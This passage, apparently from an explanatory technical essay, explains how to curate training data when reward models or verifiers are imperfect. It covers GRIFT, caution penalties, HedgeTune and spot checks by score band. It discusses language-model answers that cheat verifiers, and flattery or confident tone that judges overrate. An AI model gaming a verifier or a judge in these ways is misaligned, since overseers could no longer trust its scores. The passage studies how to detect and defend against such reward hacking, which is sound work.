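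GRIFT calculates how training on each answer would change the model's weights and sorts the answers into two clusters by this pattern. A strong language model reads 16 examples from each cluster to determine which cluster contains the cheats. GRIFT then selects among answers that have already passed the verifier, and the model trains on the selection. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model can't see the hidden answers.

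| Training data | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 |
| Random choice of passing answers | 32.0 | 15.9 |
| Passing answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 |

On code, fine-tuning on randomly chosen passing answers made the model worse than before, even though all of those answers had the highest possible score.

### Matching the remedy to the error

Averaging repeated scores reduces run-to-run error, and a curator can save money by rescoring only the leading revisions. Those revisions then have more reliable scores than the rest, which makes shrinkage useful for ranking as well as for estimating quality. Suppose quality and the error of a single score each have variance 1. A revision scored once, at 2.0 above the mean, has an expected quality 1.0 above the mean. Another that averaged 1.5 above the mean over four independent scores has a reliability of 0.8 and an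 expected quality 1.2 above the mean, so it should rank higher despite its lower average score.

Neither method corrects a mistake that the scorer repeats. A scorer that doesn't make the same mistake may correct it, but adding more judges of the same kind helps much less than adding independent ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models provided about as much information as two independent votes. If the same applied to averaged scores, nine judges would raise reliability from 0.50 to 0.67, rather than to the 0.90 expected from nine independent judges.

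Another remedy is the penalty for unusual answers described earlier, which Yu and colleagues call caution. The curator selects by

S − λα,

where α is the squared error of the small network that predicts the reward model's internal features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network needs no quality labels. It also shouldn't be too powerful, because a larger network predicted the features of unusual answers well too and was worse at detecting them.

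The penalty improved accuracy on grade-school math and also on harder tasks that the network had not been trained on. The table gives accuracy in percent at n = 512.

| Selection by | Competition math | Difficult reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Score and penalty | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On both tasks, ignoring the score worked best, which is stronger evidence that the reward model was weak than that the penalty was strong. Yu and colleagues tested caution for choosing final answers, not training data. When caution is used to choose training data, discarding unfamiliar answers makes the data less varied and may remove a good solution that the model rarely finds. Caution also can't detect a mistake that is common among the ordinary answers, because the network learns to predict those answers.

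HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, adjusts how hard the rule selects instead of changing the scores. From a sample of answers with both scores and true quality, it estimates the percentile curve r(u) introduced earlier and finds the n at which

∫₀¹ r(u)·(1 + n·log u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The left side is the slope of average quality as n increases, so a solution marks a turning point. Since there can be several turning points, a curator should plot average quality over the whole range of n rather than accept the first solution.

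HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule, which picks each answer with probability proportional to exp(λS), where S is the answer's score and λ sets how strongly the rule favors high scores. With λ = 1, revisions scoring 7.8, 7.3 and 6.0 are picked with probabilities of 56, 34 and 9 percent. A very large λ gives best-of-n, and λ = 0 gives a random choice. At the best λ, a higher score percentile no longer goes with higher true quality among the answers the rule picks. With imperfect scorers trained on partly wrong labels, the tuned rule reached the peak quality of best-of-n and avoided its decline at large n. When higher scores always went with lower true quality, the best setting was λ = 0.

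Softer selection should suit training data because it keeps a wider range of answers. If the scorer systematically overrates some answers, though, softer selection makes them less common but doesn't eliminate them. If the curator can identify what the overrated answers have in common, filtering them out directly is better.

### A spot check by score band

The right remedy depends on which kind of error the scorer makes. A curator can identify the error by having an expert rate the quality of random samples from several score bands, including the top one, and plotting average quality against average score.

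The table applies this to the flattery example, with and without the 1 percent of overrated answers.

| Score band | Score, random error only | Quality, random error only | Score, with overrated answers | Quality, with overrated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 50th to 90th percentile | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 90th to 98th percentile | 7.6 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
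| Top 2 percent | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 6.4 |

With random error only, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.5, which is the reliability. A straight line with a slope below 1 suggests random error, and the curator can keep the filter strict and discount the scores. With the overrated answers, the lower three bands look almost the same, but quality falls in the top one. A bend or fall at the top suggests systematic or heavy-tailed error. Reading the overrated answers helps to distinguish the two, because a systematic error usually leaves a feature that many of them share.

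For best-of-n, the bands should be ranks within each prompt, such as the winners, the runners-up and the lower half of each batch. Otherwise, differences in prompt difficulty will make the scorer look better than it is. A line that flattens near maximum quality is not a warning sign, because quality has little room left to rise.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of δ between two bands, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of labels needed in each band is roughly

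m = 16σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality within a band. In the example σ is about 1 and the drop is 0.4 points, so each band needs about 100 labels. Halving the drop would quadruple that number. For answers that are simply right or wrong, σ² is q(1 − q), where q is the average share of correct answers in the two bands. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent correct takes about 300 labels per band, and a fall from 80 to 60 percent takes about 84.

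A departure from the linear trend is easier to detect than an outright drop in quality. A line through the lower three bands predicts a quality of about 7.4 for the top band, a full point above its actual quality. About 20 labels per band would usually be enough to detect a gap that large, so a curator could start with 20 labels per band and add more only if the top band looks low.

A small random sample can miss rare flaws. If 2 percent of the selected answers have a serious flaw, the probability that 50 random checks find none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Finding at least one with 95 percent probability takes 149 checks. At the 1.2 percent rate of cheating in *Countdown-Code*, 50 checks would find no cheats 55 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of finding at least one would take 249 checks.

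Sampling the top band makes a flaw much easier to find if the scorer overrates it. Fifty checks of the whole pool would find no flattering answers 60 percent of the time, but these answers make up 39 percent of the top band, so 50 checks there would almost certainly find some. A pass-or-fail verifier has no such band because it gives outputs that cheat the same score as every other output that passes.

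A straight line also doesn't guarantee that training is safe. If the judge gives higher scores to a confident tone that is unrelated to quality, the effect will look like noise in the plot, but the model will still learn the tone. The curator can look for such patterns without expert labels by comparing the selected answers with the whole pool on length, formatting, tone and common phrases.
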